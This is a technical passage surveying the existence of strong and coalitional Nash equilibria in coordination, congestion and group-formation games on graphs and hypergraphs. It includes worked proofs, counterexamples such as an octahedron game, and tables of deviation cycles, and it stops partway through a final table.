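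Another approach adapts the standard existence proof for Nash equilibria, which looks for an outcome where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. A coalition may have no such best reply, since its members can disagree about which joint choice is best. Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, therefore give each coalition a weighted sum of its members' payoffs to maximise. They assume that strategy sets are compact and convex and that payoffs are continuous and concave. Their additional condition, coalition consistency, requires weights such that, for every joint strategy x, there is a joint strategy z in which the members of every coalition S play strategies that maximise S's weighted sum when everyone outside S plays as in x.

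The same z has to work for all coalitions, including each player alone. If such a z exists for every x, a fixed-point theorem gives an x for which we can take z = x. This x is a strong equilibrium because a deviation that benefited every member of a coalition would raise that coalition's weighted sum, which is already at its maximum.

Their example of a game that fails the condition has two players, who choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are

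u₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂ and u₂ = 2x₁ − x₂.

Each player's number is a contribution that costs the player 1 per unit and brings the other player 2. Alone, each does best to contribute nothing, so (0, 0) is the only Nash equilibrium and both get 0. If both contribute 1, both get 1, so there is no strong equilibrium. To see that coalition consistency fails, let the pair give weight w to player 1 and 1 − w to player 2. Their weighted sum is

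(2 − 3w)x₁ + (3w − 1)x₂.

If w is below ⅔, the pair must set x₁ = 1 to maximise this sum, and if w is above ⅓, it must set x₂ = 1. Every w satisfies at least one of these conditions. But the players on their own require x₁ = x₂ = 0, so no z works for all coalitions.

The condition can hold in a game of the same general kind. Suppose the payoffs are u₁ = −x₁² + x₂ + 1 and u₂ = x₁ − x₂² + 1, where player 1 chooses x₁ between ⅓ and 2 and player 2 chooses x₂ between ¾ and 2. Acting alone, each player chooses the lowest number allowed. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum of their payoffs is also highest at (⅓, ¾), which is therefore a strong equilibrium. The lower limits make the players' individual choices match the choice that is best for them jointly. If the limits were 0 instead, each player acting alone would choose 0 and get 1, while both could get 1¼ by choosing ½.

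Nessah and Tian also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a strong equilibrium to exist, and a procedure for computing one. *Coalitional Nash Equilibria* (Laraki, 2014) studies games in which only certain coalitions may deviate. The stable outcomes are the Nash equilibria if only single players may deviate, and the strong equilibria if every coalition may. Laraki gives existence conditions for the general case.

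### Searching a whole family of games

*Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) uses a stricter notion of stability than k-equilibrium, which only rules out joint changes by up to k players that benefit all of them. In a k-lateral equilibrium, no joint change by any k players can raise the payoff of even one of them, whatever it does to the others.

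A voting example of theirs shows how much the two notions can differ. Five players elect one of themselves leader by majority vote, and each cares only about being elected. Suppose all five vote for player 1. If any two change their votes, player 1 still wins, so the outcome is a 2-lateral equilibrium. Three players could elect player 2 instead, so it is not a 3-lateral equilibrium. It is still a strong equilibrium, because no player can change the result alone and only the new leader would gain from a change.

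Since k-lateral equilibria are rare in individual games, Blagojević and Schütte look for them in families of games that depend on a parameter, such as a government's economic plan. They state a theorem that guarantees a k-lateral equilibrium in at least one game in the family if certain conditions hold. Strategy sets must be compact and convex, and each player's payoff must be quasi-concave in their own strategy, which means that for any payoff level, the strategies that yield at least that much form a convex set. A topological condition also requires, roughly, that the strategy sets twist enough as the parameter varies.

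The amount of twisting the theorem requires depends on how the groups of k players overlap. One sorts these groups into the fewest batches such that no two groups in a batch share a player. With four players and k = 2, the six pairs fit into three batches of two. The condition is stronger when more batches are needed. Blagojević and Schütte apply the theorem to an economy of producers and consumers and conclude that a state can plan the available resources and goods so that the economy has a k-lateral equilibrium for any chosen k.

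However, the theorem seems to need a further assumption. Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, with payoffs x₂² − x₁² and x₁² − x₂². In a 2-lateral equilibrium, each player would have to get their highest possible payoff, 1, which is impossible because the payoffs always add up to 0. Yet a family consisting only of copies of this game can satisfy all the stated conditions, since the payoffs depend only on squares and stay the same if the strategy sets are flipped. The proof relies on every group having a joint reply that is best for all its members at once, which these two players lack.

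## Equal weights: graphs on which a strong equilibrium always exists

A link is matching if its ends have the same colour, and Φ is the total weight of the matching links. A profitable deviation can lower Φ if the deviators gain enough matching links with one another. If every link has weight 1, the shape of the graph limits how many such links a coalition can gain. Apt and colleagues state this limit as a lemma, from which most of their existence results follow. In this setting, Φ is the number of matching links, social welfare is still 2Φ, and each player has their own list of colours.

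### How far welfare can fall

A cycle is a route along links that returns to its starting player without visiting anyone else twice. For a coalition K, let τ(K) be the smallest number of links inside K whose removal leaves K without cycles. It is 0 if K has no cycle and 1 if K is a triangle. For four players who are all linked to one another, it is 3, because at most three of their six links can remain without forming a cycle.

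The key lemma is that a profitable deviation by K changes social welfare by more than −2τ(K). The proof starts from the identity in the previous section, where I is the change in the number of matching links inside K:

change in Φ = sum of the members' gains − I.

1. Remove τ(K) links so that K has no cycles. A graph without cycles has fewer links than players, so at most |K| − 1 links remain.
2. Each link inside K, removed or not, adds at most 1 to I. So I is at most |K| − 1 + τ(K).
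3. Payoffs are whole numbers, so every member of K gains at least 1, and the gains add up to at least |K|.
4. The change in Φ is therefore at least |K| − (|K| − 1 + τ(K)) = 1 − τ(K). Welfare changes by at least 2 − 2τ(K), which is more than −2τ(K).

The bound cannot be improved. In the earlier game with private colours, four linked players, each with two followers, lower Φ from 8 to 6 by switching to x together. Since τ is 3, a fall of 2 is the largest possible under the lemma. With ten linked players, τ is 36 and Φ falls by 35.

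The third step fails if links have different weights. Suppose four players form a path in which the middle link has weight 1 and the outer links have weight 0.9. The two middle players can match their outer neighbours or switch to a colour available only to the two of them. If they switch together, each gains 0.1, but Φ drops from 1.8 to 1, even though the graph has no cycle. The step also fails with whole-number weights such as 10 and 9, where each middle player gains 1 and Φ drops from 18 to 10. The proof requires each deviator to gain at least as much as a single link can add to Φ, and equal weights guarantee this.

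### Only a whole cycle can keep welfare from rising

The same calculation gives a sharper result, because the removed links count against Φ only if more of them match after the deviation than before. If the number of matching removed links does not increase, Φ rises by at least 1.

Suppose every cycle in K has a link that already matched before the deviation or does not match after it. Removing one such link from each cycle leaves K with no cycles, and none of the removed links went from not matching to matching, so Φ rises. Welfare can therefore fail to rise only if K contains a cycle that had no matching link before the deviation and has a single colour after it.

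Two players cannot form a cycle, so every profitable deviation by one or two players raises Φ. Any sequence of such deviations must therefore end in a 2-equilibrium, so a 2-equilibrium always exists when weights are equal.

The same reasoning covers larger coalitions if the graph has no short cycles. On a square grid, for example, the shortest cycle has four players, so any profitable deviation by three players raises Φ, and a 3-equilibrium exists. Without such a restriction, only a 2-equilibrium is guaranteed, because a game based on an octahedron has no 3-equilibrium.

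If the graph has no cycles (is a forest), every profitable deviation by a coalition of any size raises Φ, so all improvement paths end and every outcome with the highest possible welfare is a strong equilibrium. Apt and colleagues extend this to colour forests, which may have cycles, but where the players who have any given colour on their lists form a forest. The players on a cycle can therefore never all choose the same colour. A triangle whose players have the lists {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c} is a colour forest, since only two players can choose any given colour. Any graph in which each colour is on at most two lists is also a colour forest, however dense the graph is.

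With only two colours, links inside the coalition keep their status, so the two-colour theorem for equal weights also follows.

### One cycle in each part of the graph

In a pseudoforest, each connected part of the graph has at most one cycle. A profitable deviation can now leave Φ unchanged, but it cannot lower it. The deviating coalition splits into connected pieces with no links between them, and each piece gains independently of the others. Each piece has at most one cycle, so its τ is at most 1 and its move cannot lower Φ.

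If Φ stays the same overall, it stays the same for every piece. Each piece then contains a cycle that had no matching links before and now has a single colour. No other cycle in that part of the graph could have lost its single colour, so the number of single-colour cycles has increased.

This gives a potential that ranks outcomes by welfare and breaks ties in favour of the outcome with more one-colour cycles. Every profitable deviation leads to a higher-ranked outcome, so every improvement path ends. The highest-ranked outcome is a strong equilibrium and has maximum welfare.

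Here is a complete path on a graph with eight players. Players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another. Player 1 also has links to 4, 5 and 6, player 2 to 7, and player 3 to 8. The lists are:

- Player 1: red or white.
- Player 2: green or white.
- Player 3: blue or white.
- Players 5 and 6: red or yellow.
- Players 4, 7 and 8: only red, green and blue respectively.

At the start, player 1 is white, 2 is green, 3 is blue, and 5 and 6 are yellow.

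| Deviation | Gains | Matching links afterwards | Welfare | One-colour cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2–7, 3–8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 switches to red | 1: from 0 to 1 | 1–4, 2–7, 3–8 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 switch to white | each from 1 to 2 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 5 and 6 switch to red | 1: from 2 to 3; 5 and 6: from 0 to 1 | 1–4, 1–5, 1–6, 2–3 | 8 | 0 |

In the second deviation, the three players gain 3 in total and players 4, 7 and 8 lose 3, so welfare stays at 6, but the triangle is now entirely white. The third deviation breaks up this triangle, which is possible only because it raises welfare.

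The path ends there. Player 1 cannot get more than 3. Players 2 and 3 get 1 each and could get 2 only if player 1 switched back to white. Players 5 and 6 each match their only neighbour, and the rest have no choice of colour.

This strong equilibrium does not have the highest welfare. If players 5 and 6 had switched to red right after player 1 first did, player 1 would have had a payoff of 3 and would not have joined the move to white. Players 2 and 3 would have stayed with 7 and 8, and the path would have ended with a welfare of 10.

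### Many cycles that share no links

The guarantee is weaker if a connected part of the graph has several cycles, even if no two of them share a link. For these graphs, Apt and colleagues prove that a k-equilibrium exists, where k is the length of the shortest cycle. Since a cycle has at least three players, there is always a 3-equilibrium.

A coalition of at most k players can contain a cycle only if it consists of exactly the players on that cycle. Φ therefore never falls, and from some point on it stays constant. Every deviation after that gives a single colour to a cycle of k players that had no matching links. It remains to show that this cannot go on forever:

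1. The graph has at least one cycle that meets the other cycles in at most one player. Otherwise one could walk from cycle to cycle, entering and leaving each at different players, until the walk closed up into a new cycle that shared links with the old ones.
2. That cycle has a link whose two ends lie on no other cycle. Neither end can take part in a later deviation except with the whole of this cycle.
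3. Once the cycle has a single colour, the two ends match. The cycle can deviate again only if they do not match, so it deviates at most once.
4. After that, the link between the two ends no longer matters. Delete it, which leaves a graph with one cycle fewer, and repeat the argument.

The paper's introduction lists these graphs as having strong equilibria, but the theorem covers only coalitions of up to k players. Larger coalitions can lower Φ. For example, suppose two triangles share one player, who has three followers with the same private colour, while each of the other four players has one follower. If all five players leave their private colours for a common colour x, the shared player's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and the others' from 1 to 2, but Φ drops from 7 to 6. This game still has a strong equilibrium, with all five at x, but proving that every such graph has one would take a different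 argument.

### Complete graphs and the sorted list of payoffs

In a complete graph, every player is linked to every other player. Such a graph has many cycles, so the key lemma is of little use here. But each player's payoff is the number of other players with the same colour, so players who share a colour always have the same payoff.

This is enough for a different potential. Apt and colleagues call a game uniform if any two neighbours with the same colour have the same payoff. Suppose a coalition makes a profitable deviation in a uniform game, and let M be the highest payoff any deviator has afterwards.

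1. Any player i who loses did not move, so a neighbour j who shared i's colour must have left.
2. Before the deviation, j had the same payoff as i. Since j gained by moving, i's old payoff was lower than j's new one and hence lower than M.
3. So nobody who had M or more has lost anything, while a deviator who now has M had less before.

If we sort the old and new payoffs from highest to lowest, the new list has the larger payoff at the first place where the two lists differ. Every improvement path therefore ends in a strong equilibrium.

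The comparison here starts with the players who are best off, whereas in the bottleneck games of Harks and colleagues it starts with those who are worst off. The resulting outcomes can be unequal. Take the earlier game in which four players have two followers each, and add links between all twelve players. If the four leaders stay with their followers, everyone gets 2 and welfare is 24. But the leaders can move to x together and get 3 each, which leaves each follower with 1. Welfare falls to 20, but the sorted list rises because its first entry goes from 2 to 3. The second outcome is the only strong equilibrium. So on a complete graph, unlike on a colour forest or pseudoforest, there may be no welfare-maximising outcome that is a strong equilibrium.

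The argument also applies to colour-complete graphs, where the players who can choose a given colour form separate clusters. All players in a cluster are linked to one another, and there are no links between clusters. The clusters can differ from colour to colour. For example, a club might have branches in several towns, where the potential members in each town all know one another but know none of those in other towns.

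### Congestion games with one resource per player

Games on colour-complete graphs are also congestion games, which game theorists had studied earlier. In a congestion game, players choose among resources such as roads or servers, and each user's payoff from a resource depends on how many players use it. On a colour-complete graph, each cluster of players who can choose a given colour corresponds to a resource that gives each user a payoff of k − 1 when k players use it.

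Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, study games in which more users never make a resource worse. If each player uses a single resource from their own list, the following procedure finds a strong equilibrium. It first calculates, for each resource, what its users would get if every player who could choose it did so. It then selects the resource with the highest result, assigns every player who can choose that resource to it, and repeats with the remaining players and resources.

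In the game with twelve players, the four leaders are assigned to x first, because they can get 3 there and no private colour can give anyone more than 2. The followers then go to their own colours. The outcome is stable because the first group assigned has the highest payoff available in the game, so none of its members will deviate. No remaining player can use that group's resource, so the second group has the highest payoff available to anyone who is left, and the same reasoning applies to each later group.

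The sorted-list argument also works for these games, since users of the same resource have the same payoff, which falls only when one of them leaves for a higher payoff. Every improvement path therefore ends, whichever coalitions move.

However, not every Nash equilibrium is strong. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give an example in which two players each choose between a facility that costs 2 and one that costs 1, and split the cost equally if they choose the same one. If both choose the expensive facility, each pays 1. A player who switches alone still pays 1, so neither gains by doing so, but if both switch, each pays ½.

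When crowding hurts instead, every Nash equilibrium is strong as long as each player uses one resource, as Holzman and Law-Yone observed in *Strong equilibrium in congestion games* (1997). Suppose that every member of a coalition gained by deviating from a Nash equilibrium. If a resource ended up with more users than before, a deviator who moved there would get no more than by moving there alone, which would not have raised their payoff. So no resource has more users, and therefore none has fewer. Each deviator must then have replaced another deviator and now gets what that player got before. Since the replaced player also gained by moving, payoffs keep rising as we go from each deviator to the one they replaced, which is impossible with finitely many players.

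The guarantee of a strong equilibrium for resources that are better when shared mostly disappears if players can use several resources at once. Suppose that resources y and z each cost a user 3 if used alone and 1 if shared. Player 1 must use y and may add z, while player 2 must use z and may add y. If both players use both resources, each has a total cost of 2. But leaving out the optional resource lowers a player's cost by 1, whatever the other player does. Both therefore leave it out and end up with a cost of 3, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that a collection of resource sets guarantees a strong equilibrium, whatever the payoffs and the players' lists, only if any two of the sets are disjoint apart from resources that everybody has to use, which means that players are in effect choosing single resources.

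That guarantee does not cover coordination games on most graphs. A coordination game can be written as a congestion game by giving each link a separate resource for every colour. Each resource gives 1 to each of its users if both ends of the link use it. A player who chooses red then uses the red resources of all their links, and neighbours' sets of resources overlap without being equal. Apt and colleagues note that the theorem of Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz covers only complete graphs and graphs in which nobody has more than one link.

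The theorem is so restrictive partly because it covers every assignment of lists. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, consider players who can take any route through a network from their origin to their destination. Costs fall when more players share a road. If all players have the same origin and destination, a strong equilibrium always exists, because everyone can take the route that is cheapest when all share it. If only the origin is the same, the networks that guarantee a strong equilibrium are exactly the series-parallel ones, built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If origins differ too, the class is smaller but still includes networks in which routes overlap.

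### Tastes for the options themselves

In the games so far, players care only about who chooses the same option as they do. *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium in a Group Formation Game with Positive Externalities* (Konishi, Le Breton and Weber, 1997) studies games in which players may also care which option they share. *Stable Partitions in a Model with Group-Dependent Feasible Sets* (Le Breton and Weber, 2003) reports one of the 1997 paper's results, that a Nash equilibrium exists if a player's payoff is their taste for the option plus a benefit that depends only on the size of the group and is the same for everyone. The result assumes that the options lie on a line and that a player likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

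Le Breton and Weber show that to check for strong equilibrium in such games, it is enough to consider coalitions whose members all move to the same option. If a coalition can gain by splitting up among several options, the members who move to any one of them also gain when everyone else stays where they are. Nobody already at that option leaves, so these members have at least as much company there as when the whole coalition moves.

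Strong equilibria need not exist even when all links have the same weight and the graph is a triangle. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (2026), in *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*, give an example in which each player gets 3 from every companion and can also stay out and get 0. The options have these costs:

| | Option a | Option b | Option c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
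| Player 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Two companions are worth only 6, so no player will choose an option that costs them 10, and each option suits only two players. If players 1 and 2 are at b, they get 2 and 1. Players 2 and 3 can then move to c, where player 2 gets 2 and player 3 gets 1 instead of 0. Next, players 3 and 1 do better at a, and then players 1 and 2 do better at b again. The preferences are circular, as in Woeginger's example. Without the costs, both players in any pair would get 3 and neither would leave. With the costs, a player can change partners for a gain of 1, a third of what a link is worth, so the key lemma no longer applies.

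Tastes like these cannot arise if the options lie on a line and each player likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite. Each of the three options is somebody's worst, whereas the middle option on a line is nobody's worst. Le Breton and Weber prove that a strong equilibrium exists if each player's payoff is a benefit from group size, which is the same for everyone, minus the distance between the chosen option and the player's favourite point. The result still holds if players have limited lists of options, provided that each list is an unbroken stretch of the line around the player's favourite, and that any option available to two players is also available to everyone whose favourite lies between theirs. It does not extend to all tastes that merely decline on either side of a favourite.

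Konishi and colleagues also prove that with non-negative weights, a strong equilibrium exists if there are only two options besides staying out. They start with everyone at one option and let players drop out until nobody there would prefer to stay out. Whenever a coalition can gain by moving to the other option, it moves, and anyone left behind who would now do better by staying out drops out. The group at the second option only grows, and its members never become worse off, so the process ends.

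For any number of options, the 2026 paper proposes landscape equilibrium, a weaker form of stability that considers only deviations in which deviators who end up at the same option all came from the same option. If players cannot stay out, any outcome that maximises the sum of Φ and the players' tastes is a landscape equilibrium, whatever the size and sign of the symmetric weights. This is because any profitable deviation of this kind contains a profitable deviation, possibly itself, in which deviators who leave the same option also go to the same option. Two deviators are then companions after the move exactly if they were companions before, so I is 0 in the identity and the sum rises. But landscape equilibrium excludes moves that can prevent a strong equilibrium from existing, such as three players leaving three different colours for white.

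### Groups that pay only if everyone agrees

A link joins two players, but some benefits require more. For example, a trio needs all three members to turn up at the same place. *Synchronisation Games on Hypergraphs* (Simon and Wojtczak, 2017) represents such groups by hyperedges, which are sets of two or more players. A hyperedge adds its weight to each member's payoff if all members choose the same colour, and adds nothing otherwise. The weight may depend on the colour.

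The total weight of the hyperedges with a single colour is a potential for moves by one player, so there is always a Nash equilibrium. For strong equilibria, Simon and Wojtczak assume positive weights, which need not be equal, and look for hypergraphs without cycles. When every hyperedge has two members, these are forests. The path with weights 0.9, 1 and 0.9 shows that Φ need not rise on a forest with unequal weights, so the proof works through the graph from the outside in. On a tree, it goes roughly as follows:

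1. Choose one player as the root. Starting with the players furthest from the root, work out for each player and colour how much they would get from the neighbours further out, if those neighbours responded in their own best interest.
2. Let the root choose the colour that gives it the most.
3. Working outwards, let each player choose their best colour given the choice of the neighbour nearer the root, and match that neighbour in case of a tie.

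Suppose a coalition can then gain by moving to one colour. Its member nearest the root has already taken into account what it would get from the neighbour nearer the root. Any neighbours further out who would join the move would also have joined in the first step, so this member has already considered their contribution too. It therefore cannot gain, which is a contradiction. On the path, the procedure has the two middle players choose their common colour and get 1 each.

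With larger groups, there are several ways to define a cycle. Under the strictest definition of acyclicity, Berge acyclicity, two groups may share at most one player, and no chain of groups may lead back to its start through different players. Simon and Wojtczak find a strong equilibrium for these hypergraphs in time proportional to the number of players. They also prove that one exists for the broader class of β-acyclic hypergraphs. These may contain nested groups, such as a trio {1,2,3} together with the pairs {1,2} and {2,3}, but not closed chains of three or more groups in which each player who connects two neighbouring groups belongs to no other group in the chain. The proof for this class uses a procedure that can take exponential time.

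The result does not extend to the still broader class of α-acyclic hypergraphs. In the counterexample, players 1, 2 and 3 have the lists {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}, and player 4 can only choose c. The links have these weights: 5 between 1 and 2, 6 between 1 and 3, 2 between 2 and 3, 1 between 2 and 4, and 5 between 3 and 4. The game has two Nash equilibria:

- Player 1 chooses a and the others choose c. Players 1 and 2 then have 0 and 3, and by switching to b together they get 5 each.
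- Players 1 and 2 choose b, and players 3 and 4 choose c. Players 1 and 3 have 5 each, and by switching to a together they get 6 each.

So there is not even a 2-equilibrium. The graph has cycles, but adding a hyperedge containing all four players makes it α-acyclic. The four players have no colour in common, so the new hyperedge never adds to any player's payoff, and the game still has no 2-equilibrium.

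## Equal weights: games with no strong equilibrium

When every link has weight 1, a 2-equilibrium always exists, but a 3-equilibrium may not. Apt and colleagues construct a game with ten players and four colours that has no 3-equilibrium.

### Ten players on an octahedron

In this game, six players sit at the corners of an octahedron, and each is linked to all the others except the one opposite. Each corner player has a list of two colours from a, b, c and d, and no two of them have the same list. They are named after their lists, so player AB can choose a or b. Four of the corner players each have a follower, who is linked to no one else and can choose only one colour.

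| Player | Colours | Linked corners | Follower's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | a, b | BC, DA, AC, BD | b |
| BC | b, c | AB, CD, AC, BD | c |
| CD | c, d | BC, DA, AC, BD | d |
| DA | d, a | AB, CD, AC, BD | a |
| AC | a, c | AB, BC, CD, DA | none |
| BD | b, d | AB, BC, CD, DA | none |

The octahedron has 12 edges, and the followers bring the number of links to 16. Two corner players are linked exactly when their lists share a colour.

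Only four of the octahedron's eight triangles can have a single colour, one for each colour. The triangle for colour a consists of the three players with a on their lists, AB, DA and AC. The other four triangles, such as AB, BC and AC, have no colour that all three players can choose. Any two of the four usable triangles share one player, who can have only one colour at a time. For example, AB belongs to the triangles for a and b. So at most one of the four triangles can have a single colour at any time.

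The game also has a symmetry that shortens the proof. If we replace a by b, b by c, c by d and d by a throughout, including in the players' names, we get the same game.

### Why some coalition of at most three can always gain

We first consider colourings in which no triangle has a single colour. In any such colouring, some player can gain by deviating alone. By symmetry, we can assume that AC chooses a.

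1. If DA chooses d, it matches at most one other player, since two would complete the triangle for d. Switching to a gives it 2, from AC and its follower. So DA must choose a for the colouring to be stable.
2. AB must then choose b, or the triangle for a would have a single colour. If AB matches only its follower, it gains by switching to a, where it would match AC and DA. So one of BC and BD must also choose b, but not both.
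3. If it is BC, then BD chooses d and matches at most CD. It gains by switching to b, where it would match AB and BC.
4. If it is BD, then BC chooses c. When CD chooses d, BC matches only its follower and gains by joining AB and BD at b. When CD chooses c, AC matches only DA and gains by joining BC and CD at c.

Now suppose a triangle does have a single colour, and by symmetry let it be the triangle for a. AB gets 2 from AC and DA. It could get 3 at b, one each from its follower, BC and BD. Whether that move is possible depends on the colours of BC and CD.

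If BC and CD do not both choose c, then BC and BD each get at most 1. If AB, BC and BD all chose b, they would get 3, 2 and 2 respectively. Those of the three not already choosing b therefore gain by switching to it together.

If BC and CD both choose c, CD gets 1 and BD gets nothing. If CD and BD were both at d, CD would get 2, from its follower and BD, and BD would get 1 from CD. So CD gains by switching to d alone if BD is already there, and otherwise both gain by switching together.

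This covers every colouring, so the game has no 3-equilibrium and hence no strong equilibrium. The four colourings below are 2-equilibria, and each leads to the next.

| | AB | BC | CD | DA | AC | BD | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d | a | a | d | AB, BC and BD switch to b |
| 2 | b | b | d | a | a | b | BC, CD and AC switch to c |
| 3 | b | c | c | a | c | b | CD, DA and BD switch to d |
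| 4 | b | c | d | d | c | d | DA, AB and AC switch to a |

The fourth move restores the first colouring. In every move, one deviator's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and the other two deviators' payoffs rise from 1 to 2. The three gain three matching links with one another, which equals their total gain of 3, so Φ stays at 7. No colouring of this game has a higher Φ, so even a colouring with the best welfare is not a strong equilibrium. At each stage, the move in the table is the only profitable one, so players who reach any of these colourings cycle through them forever.

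Without the followers, the game would have a strong equilibrium. The three players in a one-colour triangle would each get 2, the most any corner player could get, so the other three could not persuade any of them to leave. A follower gives one player in each triangle a reason to leave for another triangle. For instance, AB leaves the colour-a triangle because its follower makes colour b worth 3.

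### The same instability in a market

*Graphical One-Sided Markets with Exchange Costs* (Ishizuka, 2023) uses the octahedron game to show that a market can lack a stable allocation. Each agent in this market holds one item and benefits when friends hold neighbouring items, just as people benefit from living near their friends. Agents can trade items, and a trade may cost them something or earn them a payment.

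Ishizuka turns a coordination game into such a market by creating one item for each colour on each player's list. Items of the same colour are neighbours. Each player holds one of their own items and dummy agents hold the rest, so changing colour means trading with a dummy. A deviation by k players becomes an exchange among 2k agents. Since the octahedron game has no 3-equilibrium, the corresponding 16-agent market has no allocation stable against exchanges among up to six agents.

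An allocation that is stable against exchanges between two agents always exists. Ishizuka leaves open whether the same holds for exchanges among three, four or five agents. Neither the octahedron construction nor any other equal-weight coordination game translated in this way can settle those cases, because five agents can carry out the moves of at most two players, and such a game always has a 2-equilibrium.

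### Eight players and a coalition of five

Another game of Apt and colleagues has an outcome that is stable against larger coalitions. The game has eight players, three colours and 18 links. Players 4 and 5 are each linked to every other player.

| Players | Colours | Links besides those to 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | b, c | none |
| 8 | a, b | 1, 6, 7 |
| 2 and 3 | a, b | 1 |
| 1 | a, c | 2, 3, 8 |
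| 6 and 7 | a, c | 8 |

Players 4 and 5 can meet 2, 3 and 8 at b, or 1, 6 and 7 at c. Every link among these six joins one of 2, 3 and 8 to one of 1, 6 and 7, so they can match each other only at a. The game is unchanged if we swap b with c, 8 with 1, and players 2 and 3 with 6 and 7.

Suppose there is a strong equilibrium. Its colours are almost completely forced:

1. Players 4 and 5 have the same colour. They have the same other neighbours, so if their colours differed, the one with the lower payoff could switch to the other's colour and get one more than the other had. If their payoffs were equal, either could do so. By symmetry, let their colour be b.
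2. Players 2 and 3 choose b, where 4 and 5 give them 2. At a they could match only player 1.
3. Player 8 chooses a. At b it would get 2, and players 1, 6 and 7 would get nothing, since all their neighbours would be at b. If these four were all at a, player 8 would get 3 and the others 1 each, so those not yet there would switch.
4. Players 1, 6 and 7 choose a, where they match player 8. At c they would match nobody.

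In the only remaining candidate, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose b and players 1, 6, 7 and 8 choose a. Players 4, 5 and 8 get 3, players 2 and 3 get 2, and players 1, 6 and 7 get 1. But if players 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 switch to c, players 4 and 5 get 4 and the other three get 2. So the game has no strong equilibrium.

The candidate is a 4-equilibrium because no coalition of up to four players can break it up. Players 1, 6 and 7 are not linked to one another, so they gain at c only if player 4 or 5 comes too. Players 4 and 5 already have 3, and either would need four companions at c to do better, which takes all five players. Nobody gains by moving to a or b either, since player 8 would drop from 3 to 2 at b, and players 2 and 3 would drop from 2 to 1 at a. The steps that led to the candidate used only coalitions of up to four players, so it and its mirror image are the only 4-equilibria, and neither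 is a 5-equilibrium.

The deviation by five sets off another cycle:

| Move | Gains | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 switch to c | 4 and 5: from 3 to 4; the rest: from 1 to 2 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 switch to a | 1: from 2 to 3; 2 and 3: from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 switch to b | 4 and 5: from 3 to 4; the rest: from 1 to 2 | 7 |
| 6, 7 and 8 switch to a | 8: from 2 to 3; 6 and 7: from 0 to 1 | 8 |

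Players 4 and 5 keep switching to the colour they expect to share with the most players. Each time, one of the players already using that colour switches to a to share a colour with even more players, so players 4 and 5 prefer the other colour again.

### Which coalition sizes can be the breaking point

Apt and colleagues define the transition value of a game as the number k for which it has a k-equilibrium but no (k + 1)-equilibrium. The octahedron game has transition value 2, and the eight-player game has transition value 4. With equal weights, a 2-equilibrium always exists, so the transition value cannot be 1. Apt and colleagues leave open whether 3 or any value above 4 can occur.

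Extending the eight-player game gives every larger transition value. We replace players 2 and 3 with p ≥ 2 players like them, with the same colours and links, and likewise replace players 6 and 7 with p players like them. The four steps above still lead to a single candidate, up to symmetry. In it, players 4 and 5 each get p + 1, from each other and the p players like 2 and 3. They could each get p + 2 at c, but only if player 1 and all p players like 6 and 7 moved with them, which takes a coalition of p + 3. As before, nobody else can gain, so the transition value is p + 2.

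With p = 3, for example, the game has ten players and a transition value of 5. With p = 98, it has 200 players and an outcome stable against every coalition of up to 100, but none stable against coalitions of 101. These games leave only the transition value 3 undecided.

### One colour open to everybody

Adding the same new colour, d, to every list gives the eight-player game a strong equilibrium. When everyone chooses d, all 18 links match. Players 4 and 5 get 7, players 1 and 8 get 5, and the others get 3. Welfare is 36, compared with 16 in the 4-equilibria.

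The links and their weights are the same as before, so the limited lists alone caused the instability. But shorter lists do not always make a game less stable. The octahedron game would have a strong equilibrium if every player had only one colour, or if every player had all four. Instability arises between these extremes, when the lists overlap enough for groups to compete for the same players but not enough for everyone to join one group.

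From any outcome, all the players who have not chosen d can profitably switch to it together. If they overlook d, however, they can repeat the cycle in the table forever. Apt and colleagues use this game to show that a finite path to a strong equilibrium can exist from every starting point even when some paths never end.

Leaving the old 4-equilibria also requires a coalition of at least five players. Players 4 and 5 would each need at least four companions at d to gain, and nobody else can gain there without players 4 and 5. Both outcomes therefore remain 4-equilibria after d becomes available, and players who can organise only in groups of up to four may be stuck in them.

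In other games, a strong equilibrium exists, but no sequence of profitable deviations leads to one from certain starting points, even when coalitions can be of any size. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) gives examples from a setting where one player may benefit from matching another without the reverse being true.

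## Unequal weights, individual preferences and one-way links

When all links have the same weight, a 2-equilibrium always exists, and so does a strong equilibrium if each connected part of the graph has at most one cycle. Both results depend on every deviator gaining at least the weight of one link. When weights differ, players may deviate for smaller gains, and a single triangle can be enough to rule out even a 2-equilibrium.

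### A triangle in which somebody can always gain

The following game is a version of Rahn and Schäfer's counterexample in whole numbers. Players v₀, v₁ and v₂ are all linked to one another by links of weight 2. Each can choose two of three colours and gets a bonus of 1 for one of them:

- v₀ chooses x or z, with the bonus on x.
- v₁ chooses x or y, with the bonus on y.
- v₂ chooses y or z, with the bonus on z.

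For example, three friends might want to exercise together, but each of three gyms is within reach of only a different pair of them, and each friend slightly prefers one of their two gyms. With friends as players and gyms as colours, at most one link can match at a time, because any two links share a player and need different colours.

A bonus works like a link of weight 1 to an extra player who can choose only that colour, so here Φ, the total weight of the matching links, includes the bonuses. The table lists all eight states.

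| Colours of v₀, v₁, v₂ | Payoffs | Φ | A profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
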